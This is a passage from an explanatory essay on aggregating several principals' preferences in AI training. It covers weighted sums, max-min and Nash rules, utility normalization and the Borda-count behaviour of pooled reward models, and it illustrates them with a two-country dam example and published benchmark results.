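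The penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model has the same smoothing effect. Suppose the model recommends a plan during the drought, and the reference model gives each plan a probability of one third. At equal weights, the plans score 5, 5 and 4. With penalty strength β = 1, the formula for the optimal model gives probabilities proportional to e⁵, e⁵ and e⁴, or about 42%, 42% and 16%. Other settings give these results:

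| North's weight | β | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Expected utility for North | Expected utility for South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 46% | 38% | 15% | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.51 | 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.51 | no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 |

With β = 1, an error of 0.01 in the weight does little harm, and the designer can aim for an uneven compromise. For example, a weight of 0.542 makes the odds of A against B 7 to 3. But the model sometimes recommends plan C, which leaves each country about 0.2 worse off than a fair toss would. A weaker penalty removes most of this loss but makes the outcome sensitive to the weight again.

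### Spacing the weights

Evenly spaced weights can produce a poor selection of compromises even when the front is smooth. With β = 1, if North's weight goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, only the equal weighting gives both countries an expected utility of at least 2. Raising North's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts South's expected utility from 4.8 to 1.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 changes almost nothing.

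Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, measure how fast the results move along the front as the weight changes. For a single choice between options, such as this recommendation, they derive the speed

v(w) = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂) / β

r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and Var is the variance of their difference under the current policy. The speed is how fast each principal's reward minus the penalty changes. The speed is high while the policy mixes options on which the principals disagree, and it falls once one option dominates. In the drought example, it is about 27 times as high at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.8.

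In larger problems, the designer cannot calculate the speed in advance, so SURF estimates it during training. It first trains policies at evenly spaced weights and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It then picks weights that should divide the total distance into equal parts, continues training from the existing policies, and repeats.

SURF was tested on Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against travel time. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was 17 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45 and roughly doubled the hypervolume. Optimistic linear support had a ratio of 27, which is unsurprising because it searches for corners without accounting for spacing. Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks gave nearly perfect spacing, with a ratio of 1.04, but the resulting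 policies fell short of the front.

On another benchmark, where an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, hypervolume was almost the same for every method, and only the spacing improved. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for factual accuracy. SURF lowered the average gap ratio from 5.9 to 2.9. That figure is unreliable because its standard deviation across test batches was 5.4, but a steadier measure of uneven spacing also fell, from 0.65 to 0.30. SURF so far handles only two objectives.

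### When the AI may not choose at random

The convexity theorem does not help if the AI must always act the same way in the same situation. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) gives a medical example in which the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A stochastic policy chooses treatments partly at random, which is hard to justify to doctors.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, show how much a weighted sum can miss in such cases. They used a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto-optimal routes and a front that curves inward between its two ends. They trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, at 11 weight settings for 400,000 steps each, averaging over ten trials. They also tested Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal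 point, and Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated values for each action instead of combining the rewards.

| Method | Routes found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

The linear weights found only the two extreme routes. After discounting, one is worth 1 in treasure and −1 in time, and the other 18.61 and −8.64. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of 9.8 and −4.8, which is better on both objectives than an intermediate route that Shah and Jeewa report at 6.78 and −7.46. An operator who makes many trips and cares about averages can therefore do better than the intermediate route by mixing the two extremes. But an operator who needs a medium-sized treasure on every trip can't get it from either extreme route, and the small difference in hypervolume would not show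 this.

Shah and Jeewa could not run Pareto Q-learning on a larger task with three objectives, because it stores separate values for every combination of state and action. On that task, linear weights reached a hypervolume of 71 and Chebyshev scalarization reached 49, so a method that can reach compromises in the concave parts of the Pareto front does not always find better policies.

A lottery can also be unacceptable when the decision is made only once. If North and South must choose a permanent plan for the dam, a coin toss gives one of them 10 and the other 0 for good. Both may prefer the toss beforehand, but the loser has a strong reason to abandon the agreement. Drawing lots again each year is easier to accept because, although the expected utilities are the same, the totals over many years come close to an even split. If the countries rule out every kind of lottery and rotation, only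 plans A, B and C remain, and no weights will select C.

### When returns are not utilities

The argument that both countries prefer the toss to plan C assumes the numbers are utilities. Suppose they are instead returns in money, and each government's utility is √(10 × its total return). Plan C pays 4 to each country, for a utility of 6.3. The toss pays each country 10 or 0, for a utility of 10 or 0. Its expected utility is therefore 5, so both countries prefer C.

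Researchers call this calculation the expected scalarized return. It converts the outcome of each episode into utility and then averages the utilities. The scalarized expected return averages the returns first and then converts that average into utility. The toss has an average return of 5, which converts to a utility of 7.1, so it beats C on this second measure.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain when each calculation is appropriate. The expected scalarized return suits someone who cares about the outcome of a single episode, such as a patient who will have a treatment only once, while the scalarized expected return suits someone who cares about the average over many episodes. Vamplew et al. note that most research has used the scalarized expected return, often without saying so.

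Harsanyi's theorem concerns expected utility, so applying it requires optimizing the expected scalarized return. Training on a weighted sum of the monetary returns would never select plan C, but training on an equally weighted sum of the two utilities would, because C scores 6.3 and A and B each score 5. The problem is therefore using returns as utilities, not adding utilities. Correcting this makes training harder, because the square root of a total is not the sum of the square roots. The AI has to track what each country has received so far and include those totals in the state.

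Training an agent to follow a rule about averages is difficult for a different reason. Vamplew and colleagues describe a spaceship that delivers cargo and returns with the payment. On each leg, it can take a slow, safe route, a faster route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that works 85% of the time. The owner wants the quickest policy that succeeds on at least 88% of trips.

Among the nine deterministic policies, the best is to take the faster route out and the safe route back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. It lies in a dent, so no choice of weights selects it. Applying the owner's rule at each step also fails to select it. On the way back, the AI considers only the leg ahead and picks the faster route, since 90% is above the threshold, and this forces it to take the safe route out. This policy also succeeds 90% of the time, but takes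 19.9 units.

A lottery beats both of these policies. The ship uses the teleporter out and the safe route back with probability 65%, and otherwise takes the safe route both ways. It succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that an owner may prefer the more consistent results of a deterministic policy. Under the lottery, 65% of trips have only an 85% chance of success, so the policy meets the 88% target on average but not on every trip.

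### Do fixed weights fail for language models?

Lu, Wang and colleagues base their claim on the geometry of the sliding line, which cannot find points inside a dent in the front. This is correct, but applies only if the front has dents. They also argue that no fixed weights can find the best trade-offs because a network's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear and non-convex way.

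This conclusion does not follow, because a complicated relation between parameters and scores can still produce a front without dents. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and recommends plan A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and plan B otherwise. Each country's expected utility is an S-shaped function of θ, which is neither convex nor concave. But the two expected utilities always add to 10, so the attainable results lie on a straight segment. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues show that training with a penalty for departing from a reference model is generally a non-convex problem in the policy's probabilities, but becomes convex when written in terms of occupancy measures.

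A non-convex relation makes training harder because gradient methods may stop at a poor policy even if a better one exists for the same weights. This search failure can also happen with a single reward.

The theorem does not strictly apply to networks, because it covers the set of all stationary policies and a network of fixed design can represent only some of them. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, cite the theorem to justify linear weights for robot controllers that draw each action from a normal distribution. A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot favour both a closed gate and a fully open gate over every setting in between, and therefore cannot represent a toss between plans A and B. Their method still had the best overall results of the three methods compared on seven robot tasks, so linear weights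 can work well for networks even where the theorem does not strictly apply.

A language model is more flexible, since it can give high probability to two very different answers and low probability to everything between them. But it uses the same parameters for every prompt, which could still create dents. Lu, Wang and colleagues do not show that this happens, so they have not proved that fixed weights fail for language models.

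Their experiments are better evidence about training than about the shape of the Pareto front. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three rewards, for correct, short and clear answers. They compared their two methods with three fixed weightings, which gave 50%, 33% and 25% of the weight to correctness and split the rest equally between brevity and clarity. They repeated the comparison with the training algorithms GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO.

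One method multiplies the total reward by a larger factor whenever the latest model adds to the hypervolume of the results so far. With GRPO and the weighting that favours correctness, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, and the average answer shrank from 701 to 619 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. The factor is the same for all three rewards, so their relative weights never change. Any improvement must come from better training, because the training target is still the same weighted sum.

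The other method does change the weights. It gives a reward more weight if learning it also helps with the others, or if the model still has much to learn about it. The following results all use GRPO and are averages over the best models saved during training.

| Weighting | Accuracy | Answer length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50% on correctness | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
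| Fixed, 25% on correctness | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

Changing the weights during training gave much shorter answers at the same accuracy. With REINFORCE, this method beat all three fixed weightings on every measure. With RLOO, it gave the shortest and clearest answers, but the best fixed weighting was more accurate (83.0% against 82.0%). Averaged over the three algorithms, training reached its best results about 6 steps sooner, out of roughly 70.

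However, fixed weights had reached almost the same point in the earlier experiment, where GRPO with 25% of the weight on correctness achieved an accuracy of 83.7%, an average length of 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. For the later experiment, the researchers changed the learning-rate schedule, removed the penalty for diverging from the reference model and in effect switched off a limit on the size of updates. Fixed weights then produced much longer answers. The advantage of changing weights may therefore depend on the training settings, and the result does not show that there are compromises fixed weights cannot reach.

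Changing the weights also means something different when the rewards belong to principals. In these experiments, the weight on short answers soon fell from a third to about a fifth because the model quickly learned to be brief, and most of the lost weight went to correctness. If each reward had represented a country, the training program would have cut one country's weight because its wishes were easy to satisfy. The countries would have had no say in the change, and nothing in Harsanyi's theorem supports making it.

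## Max-min, Nash and other alternatives to fixed weights

A designer who wants plan C during the drought, or the even lottery without setting the weight to exactly 0.5, can use a different social welfare function. The usual alternatives to the weighted sum are non-linear, so a gain for a principal who has little counts more than the same gain for one who already has a lot.

### The rules in the drought

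The max-min rule maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off. With two countries, the AI chooses the policy π that maximizes the smaller of their expected utilities, N(π) and S(π). During the drought, the smaller utility is 0 under plans A and B and 4 under plan C, so the AI chooses C. If the AI can randomize, choosing A or B with equal probability is better than C under this rule, because it gives each country an expected utility of 5.

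The Nash rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It maximizes the product of the gains,

(N(π) − n₀) · (S(π) − s₀)

where n₀ and s₀ are what the countries get if they fail to agree. If failure means an idle dam, both are 0. Plans A and B then score 0 and plan C scores 16, so the AI again chooses C. With lotteries, it chooses the even one, which scores 5 × 5 = 25.

The two rules can also disagree. Suppose engineers find a plan E worth 3 to North and 9 to South, and lotteries are not allowed. Max-min still selects C, because North would get less under E, while the Nash rule selects E because its product is higher (27 against 16). Because max-min counts only the worst-off principal's value, it ranks even a plan worth 4 and 9 no higher than C, unless the designer adds a tie-breaker.

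Weighted Chebyshev scalarization starts from an ideal point, which gives each principal the best result it could get under any policy. Here that is 10 for each country. The AI minimizes the larger of the two weighted shortfalls,

w · (10 − N(π)) and (1 − w) · (10 − S(π))

At equal weights, plans A and B score 5 and plan C scores 3, so C wins with the lowest score. C wins at any weight between 0.375 and 0.625, although no weighted sum would select it. If lotteries are allowed, the best policy chooses A with probability w and B otherwise. A weight of 0.7 therefore gives North a 70% chance of its favourite plan, whereas a weighted sum with that weight would guarantee it.

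*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a general version of this result. A policy minimizes the Chebyshev score for some weights exactly when no other policy is better for every principal, even in the dents of a front. This condition is slightly weaker than Pareto optimality, since it allows a result of 4 and 4 when 4 and 9 is available. The result also assumes an exact minimum, whereas for neural networks Hairi and colleagues guarantee only that no small change to the parameters would raise every principal's return.

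### Letting the options set the weights

If the AI may choose at random, the achievable results form a convex set, and the max-min and Nash solutions each maximize some weighted sum as well. For the Nash solution, the weights are 1/n and 1/s, where n and s are the two countries' gains at that solution, so the country that gains less has the larger weight. A small change of dn and ds alters the logarithm of the product of the gains by dn/n + ds/s, which is also the change in the weighted sum. Because the set is convex, the AI can move a little way towards any other achievable result. If some result had a higher weighted sum, a small move towards it would raise the product, but the Nash solution already maximizes the product.

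Suppose the drought also lowers plan B's value to South from 10 to 8. Max-min now selects A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9, which is worth about 4.4 to each country. The Nash rule keeps the even lottery, worth 5 to North and 4 to South. Both solutions maximize a weighted sum with a weight of 4/9 on North, because A and B tie at that weight. An AI that kept the old weight of 0.5 would choose A and leave South with nothing. Under max-min and Nash, the weights depend on what is feasible, while Harsanyi's representative uses the same weights for any set of options.

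The generalized Gini rule lies between max-min and the plain sum. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, plan A scores 2, plan C scores 4 and the even lottery scores 5. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some policy in the convex coverage set is always optimal under this rule. That is true only if the AI may choose between plans by lottery. Without lotteries, plan C is optimal, and it is outside that set.

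### Finding the max-min policy by searching over weights

The link to weighted sums also gives a way to compute the max-min solution. Let L(w) be the best weighted sum that any policy can reach:

L(w) = the maximum over policies of w · N(π) + (1 − w) · S(π)

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the lowest value of L(w) equals the max-min value. L(w) can't be lower than the max-min value at any weight, because a weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. That some weight reaches the max-min value follows from linear programming, with the occupancy measures of the previous section as the unknowns. In the drought, L(w) is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). It is lowest at w = 0.5, where it equals 5, the value of the even lottery to each country.

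L is convex, so a search that moves downhill cannot get stuck at a false minimum. The designer trains a policy at some weights, compares the countries' returns, moves weight towards the country with the lower return, and repeats. (A country that can make its returns look low will attract extra weight.)

The search finds the right weights but may not find the right policy, because plans A and B tie with the even lottery at w = 0.5. Park and colleagues show the same difficulty in a problem with one state, where three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. They add a bonus for random behaviour, as in CAPQL. The AI then takes the first two actions equally often and the third less often, and the policy approaches an even lottery between the first two as the bonus shrinks.

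### What a single reward cannot express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that we generally cannot take the simpler route of writing one reward function that makes an ordinary algorithm behave as max-min requires. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, it can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for several rewards only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to Harsanyi's, but theirs needs a separate proof because a policy can bring about only some of the possible lotteries over histories.

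Max-min fails this test unless one principal's return is never higher than anyone else's, whatever the AI does. In that case the AI can maximize that principal's return and ignore the rest. Rules that give one principal absolute priority or count how many principals reach a target also fail, apart from similar trivial cases.

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. In the drought, equal weights make the even lottery one of the best policies, but they rank plan A just as high, while max-min ranks plan A the same as an idle dam. It is easier to find a reward that makes one particular policy optimal, because every deterministic, stationary policy is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

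### Keeping count of past rewards

The Bellman equation fails under non-linear rules because it includes only the rewards still to come. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of an AI that maximizes the product of two totals and can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). Based on future rewards alone, (1, 1) is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the totals so far are 0 and 10, the final products are 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is better.

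As with the square-root utilities, the state has to include the rewards so far, R, and here also the number of steps left, t. Without discounting, this gives a new Bellman equation:

V(s, R, t) = the maximum over actions of E[V(s′, R + r, t − 1)]

When no steps are left, V is the welfare score of the totals. The algorithm rounds the totals to keep the table finite, but the table still grows exponentially with the number of principals. With 100 steps and totals rounded to whole numbers, each state and time step needs about 10,000 entries for two principals and about 10 billion for five.

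Peng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers. They measured the Nash score as the geometric mean of the rewards from the queues. With two queues, their method scored 7.6. A taxi that switched queues on a fixed schedule scored 6.4, and one trained on an equally weighted sum scored 0 because it left at least one queue unserved. With five queues, their method scored 2.3 and the next best scored 1.2. The results for max-min were less consistent. With two queues, the fixed schedule scored 4.1 and their method scored 3.0.

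### Non-linear rules in deep learning

Neural networks can handle much larger problems than such tables, but non-linear rules can make their training unstable. Ambadkar and colleagues tried a smooth version of a maximum, weights based on the Nash rule, and a hybrid that was non-linear only for some updates. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each version either became unstable or lost the advantage that had motivated it. The researchers give no scores for these failures, so the size of the loss is unclear.

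Their explanation is that PPO's limit on updates assumes fixed weights. A non-linear rule keeps changing the weights, which changes the real size of an update. The Nash rule is especially sensitive because it divides by each principal's estimated gain. If the true gain is 0.1 and the estimate may be off by 0.05, the weight can be anywhere from 6.7 to 20. Such errors are common early in training.

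Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, had more success with PPO by applying a non-linear rule to the reward instead of changing PPO's update. Their benchmark simulates a city that divides resources among competing demands. Of the formulas they tried, a smoothed Chebyshev rule was the most reliable on fronts with deep dents. The trained policy reached 100% of the possible hypervolume on a problem with a smooth, convex front, but only 28% and 30% on two of the hardest problems, which was still the best result among four methods. The dents may not be the only cause of the low scores, because rewards in these problems were also sparse. Another difficulty is that the ideal point is unknown in advance, so the program uses the best result so far for each objective, and the target moves whenever training finds a better one.

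Siddique and colleagues trained networks with the generalized Gini rule on three tasks. One was to protect both sea otters and the abalone they eat, another was to gather three kinds of resources, and the third was to advertise seven products. They compared a plain version of the rule with one that also tracks past rewards and one that tracks rewards and chooses at random. Envelope Q-learning, which uses linear weights, was among the baselines. The hypervolumes were as follows:

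| Method | Species (× 10⁴) | Resources (× 10⁵) | Advertising (× 10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2.35 | 17.5 | 10.55 |
| Gini rule | 2.22 | 16.9 | 10.45 |
| Gini rule with memory | 2.34 | 20.4 | 10.51 |
| Gini rule with memory and random choice | 2.91 | 24.4 | 10.62 |

The differences in advertising are far smaller than the variation between training runs. In the other two tasks, memory and random choice together more than offset the small loss from the plain Gini rule. The three Gini versions also had the highest fairness scores in every task, as measured by the Gini rule. A fairer objective therefore need not narrow the range of good policies, at least in tasks of this size.

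### Diamond's objection

Under both max-min and Nash, the even lottery scores higher than plan A and higher than plan B, even though it always results in one of those plans. Diamond argued in 1967 that it can be correct to rate a lottery above each of its outcomes. *Fairness and risk attitudes* presents his example, in which two people could receive a single good, and society can either give it to the first person for certain or let chance decide who gets it. Diamond thought society should prefer to let chance decide because this gives both people a "fair shake". Harsanyi's premises exclude this preference, because independence makes a coin toss between two equally good options exactly as good as either.

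Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their own affairs. The dam example gives this reply some practical support. If the AI tosses the coin and it lands on A, an AI that still maximizes the smaller expected utility now compares plan A, which scores 0, with another toss, which scores 5. It will toss again, and will do the same after every result. To carry out the lottery, it has to remember the first toss and treat the result as binding. An AI that maximizes a fixed weighted sum never has a reason to prefer another toss.

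Defenders of Harsanyi can also count unfair treatment as a harm. If South loses 1 unit of utility when the AI imposes plan A, but not when South loses a fair toss, then imposing A gives a total of 9 and the toss gives 10. The weighted sum now favours the toss without breaking independence. *Fairness and risk attitudes* finds some truth in this reply, but points out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether that can be done without contradiction. The reply also makes the reward harder to design, because South's reward for the same water level must depend on how the AI reached its decision.

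### Fair chances and fair results

The even lottery gives the countries equal chances but always leaves one with nothing, while Plan C gives them equal results. A non-linear rule can favour either, depending on whether the AI averages before applying the rule (the scalarized expected return) or afterwards (the expected scalarized return).

| Score | Plan A | Plan C | Even lottery over A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
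| Sum with equal weights of 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Smaller of the expected utilities | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Expected value of the smaller utility | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Product of the expected gains | 0 | 16 | 25 |
| Expected value of the product of gains | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The order of averaging makes no difference for a weighted sum. Under max-min and Nash, the lottery scores higher when averaging comes first, and plan C scores higher when it comes last. Park and colleagues average first, while Peng and colleagues average last, so two systems described as maximizing fairness could make different choices about the dam.

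Economists call these the ex ante and ex post approaches, and Mongin and Pivato describe how egalitarians disagree about them. In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) defends the ex post approach against Diamond. For each possible outcome, he finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and he averages these levels. If only the worst-off country matters, the average is 0 for plans A and B and 4 for plan C, so C is best by his criterion.

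Each approach violates a different one of Harsanyi's premises. An AI that averages first respects every preference the countries share but violates independence, which leads to the problem of repeated tosses. An AI that averages last satisfies independence but chooses plan C even though both governments prefer the lottery. A designer could compromise by scoring each option halfway between its scores under the two versions of max-min, which gives 4 for plan C and 2.5 for the lottery. This compromise violates both premises because it overrules the countries' shared preference for the lottery and still rates the lottery above both of its possible outcomes.

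## Choosing the weights and a common scale of utility

The weighted sum, max-min and the Gini rule all compare North's utilities with South's, but the unit of each country's scale is arbitrary. Equal weights have looked fair so far because each country's utilities for plans A, B and C run from 0 to 10.

Suppose North triples its numbers, without a drought:

| Plan | North, tripled | South | Total | Total after rescaling each country to run from 0 to 1 |
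|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 6 | 24 | 1.2 |

Tripling North's utilities makes an AI with equal weights choose plan A instead of C, without changing what either country prefers. The effect is the same as raising North's weight from 0.5 to 0.75. Rescaling each country's utilities to run from 0 to 1 makes the AI choose C again.

Putting different people's utilities on a common scale raises what economists call the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. In an example from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, we cannot determine from Alice's and Bob's utility functions whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. A designer who puts both functions on one scale may be making a claim about how strongly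 Alice and Bob feel, or may only want a fair procedure that gives them equal influence.

### Equal range, equal variance and equal total

Three methods set the scale from the utilities themselves. Equal range sets each principal's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, which assumes that the difference between the two matters equally to everyone. Equal variance gives each principal's utilities the same spread around their average. Equal total sets the worst option to 0 and makes each principal's utilities add up to 1.

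With only plans A, B and C, the two countries' utilities are mirror images, so all three methods treat the countries alike and the AI chooses C. The methods give different results when someone adds an option that should make no difference, such as a second version of plan A that differs only in its paperwork. Another such option is plan F, which floods North's power station and is worth −10 to North and 0 to South. Every other plan is better than F for North and no worse for South. The table shows North's effective weight on the original scales and the plan the AI chooses.

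| Method | Plans A, B and C | With a second version of A | With plan F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.50, C | 0.50, C | 0.33, B |
| Equal variance | 0.50, C | 0.51, C | 0.36, B |
| Equal total | 0.50, C | 0.38, B | 0.26, B |

Plan F hurts North under every method, although nobody would choose it, because it stretches North's scale downwards and shrinks the differences between the other plans. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that Kenneth Arrow noticed this weakness of equal range in 1951. Equal total is the only method that also fails with the duplicate, because a second copy of North's favourite raises North's total and the method then scales all of North's utilities down.

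The methods also favour different kinds of principals. Suppose there are ten plans. North wants only one of them, and South objects only to that one. Equal range and equal variance produce a tie between North's plan and the rest. Under equal total, North's plan is worth 1 to North, but each of the other nine is worth only 1/9 to South, so North's plan wins. The method favours principals who are hard to please. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it for this reason, since South's preferences are exactly the reverse of North's.

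They also argue against equal range. Suppose North likes five of the ten plans and dislikes the other five, while South has one favourite, one plan it hates and no preference among the other eight, which it places halfway between. Equal range puts both countries on a scale from 0 to 1, but North has a full point at stake in most choices between two plans and South rarely does. Equal variance compensates by multiplying South's utilities by about 2.2 relative to North's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer it as the best way to give everyone an "equal say". They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In that setting, Gustafsson objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, equal variance can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person is considering.

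Equal total is the assumption closest to the multi-principal assistance game design. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies several people who show a robot which of several levers to pull, and assumes that each person's utilities over the levers add up to 1. In a follow-up with nearly the same title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) use the assumption only in a voting example with three alternatives. Neither paper sets the worst option to 0, so adding a constant to someone's utilities changes their effective weight. If North adds 10 to each of its utilities for A, B and C, making them 20, 10 and 16, its preferences stay the same, but dividing by the new total of 46 instead of 16 cuts its effective weight to 0.26.

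*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that a fixed scale stops a principal from dominating the sum by reporting enormous numbers. A principal can still exaggerate within the scale.

### Which options set the scale

A designer could base the scale only on the plans now available, or on every plan that could ever become available. Peitler and Schlag derive both versions of equal range from axioms. They require the group's ranking of lotteries to follow expected utility, satisfy strong Pareto and treat all principals alike. They also impose two conditions from Arrow's impossibility theorem, but weaken one of them. Whichever one they weaken, equal range is the only method that remains. Under equal range, an added option can change the ranking only if some principal finds it better or worse than all the existing options. The second version of plan A passes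 this test, and plan F does not.

They use an example from the economist David Pearce to show why unavailable options might matter. A planner has two options for five kindergarten children. The first gives four of them 1,001 toys each and lets the fifth die of an illness. The second cures the fifth child and gives the others 1,000 toys each. If only these two options set the scale, one extra toy counts as much as a life, and the first option wins by four to one. If the scale also includes possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing.

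Basing the scale on the available options can also make the AI's choices cyclic. When only two options are available, all three methods give every principal's preference the same size, so the sum becomes a majority vote. Suppose a third country joins, and the three rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the AI's choices form a cycle if it is offered only two plans at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method of this kind can produce such cycles. They prefer to base the scale on all possible options, but concede that this is much harder in practice because someone has to decide which options are possible and how much each one counts.

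According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalization that respects Pareto and does not make one party a dictator will depend on irrelevant options and will sometimes reward a party for lying.

The designer could instead look for a unit outside the preferences. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proposes a common commodity, so that for anyone, a utility difference of 5 equals the value of five more units of it. If the commodity is money and North would pay 100 million dollars to have plan A rather than B, while South would pay 40 million for the reverse, those amounts set the scales, and plan F no longer matters. This method requires that an extra unit be worth the same to a country however much it already has. A rich country can also offer more for the same benefit, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues doubt that willingness to pay is a good guide to utility when wealth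 is unequal.

### Where the weights come from

Neither a common scale nor Harsanyi's theorem determines the weights. Equal weights are the simplest choice, and they follow if the AI has to treat the principals alike. With equal weights on the original scales, the AI chooses plan C.

When the principals are states, the obvious alternative is to weight them by population. If North has three million people and South has one million, North's weight is 0.75 and the AI chooses plan A. Population weights make sense if each country's utility describes its average citizen, because every citizen then counts equally. If the utilities are already national totals, population weights count the people twice.

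Weights could also be proportional to contributions, as shareholders' votes are to their shares. If one country paid 55% of the dam's cost, it would get a weight of 0.55, and the AI would still choose C. If it paid 61%, the AI would choose A, and the country that paid the other 39% would get nothing. This method gives more influence to whoever had money to put in, which may be acceptable between investors but is harder to defend between governments.

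In bargaining, the weights come from what happens if the countries fail to agree, known as the disagreement point. As in the drought, the Nash rule weights each country by 1 divided by its gain over that point. If that point is the idle dam, the rule selects plan C, and both countries gain 6, so their weights are equal.

Suppose North could build a small dam upstream, worth 4 to North and nothing to South. Plan C then gives North a gain of only 2 and South a gain of 6, for a product of 12. A lottery that picks A with probability 25% and C otherwise is worth 7 to North and 4.5 to South, so the gains are 3 and 4.5 and their product is 13.5, the highest available. The weights are proportional to 1/3 and 1/4.5, which puts 0.6 on North and 0.4 on South. North's outside option has raised its weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowered South's utility by 1.5, even though North never builds the dam.

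The Nash rule also needs no common scale. If North triples its numbers, every product triples, so the same lottery still has the highest product. The rule's weakness is that it rewards bargaining power, since a country gets more if it can manage alone or can make failure to agree painful for the other side. If the countries started with different forecasts, they may have reason to let their agreed weights shift as evidence comes in.

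### Pooled feedback and the Borda count

Developers of language models often choose weights without realizing it, by fitting a single reward model to many people's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed that this procedure amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s.

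An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random other answer. Suppose five people compare answers P, Q and R, and each always picks the one they prefer. From best to worst, three rank them P-Q-R and two rank them Q-R-P.

| Answer | Wins against the other two answers | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% against Q, 60% against R | 0.6 | 0 |
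| Q | 40% against P, 100% against R | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| R | 40% against P, 0% against Q | 0.2 | −1.2 |

The fitted reward ranks Q first, although a majority prefers P to Q. It predicts that people will choose P over Q 42% of the time, but the actual rate is 60%. The standard formula turns each pair of rewards into a predicted win rate, and no single set of rewards can match all three rates. The best fit instead sets each reward so that the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so the rewards follow the order of the Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any reward.

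Everyone prefers Q to R, so R can't be the best answer. Yet without R in the data, P would beat Q by 60% to 40%. Plan F had the same effect in the dam example. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of an answer have a similar effect, and a language model can produce any number of paraphrases.

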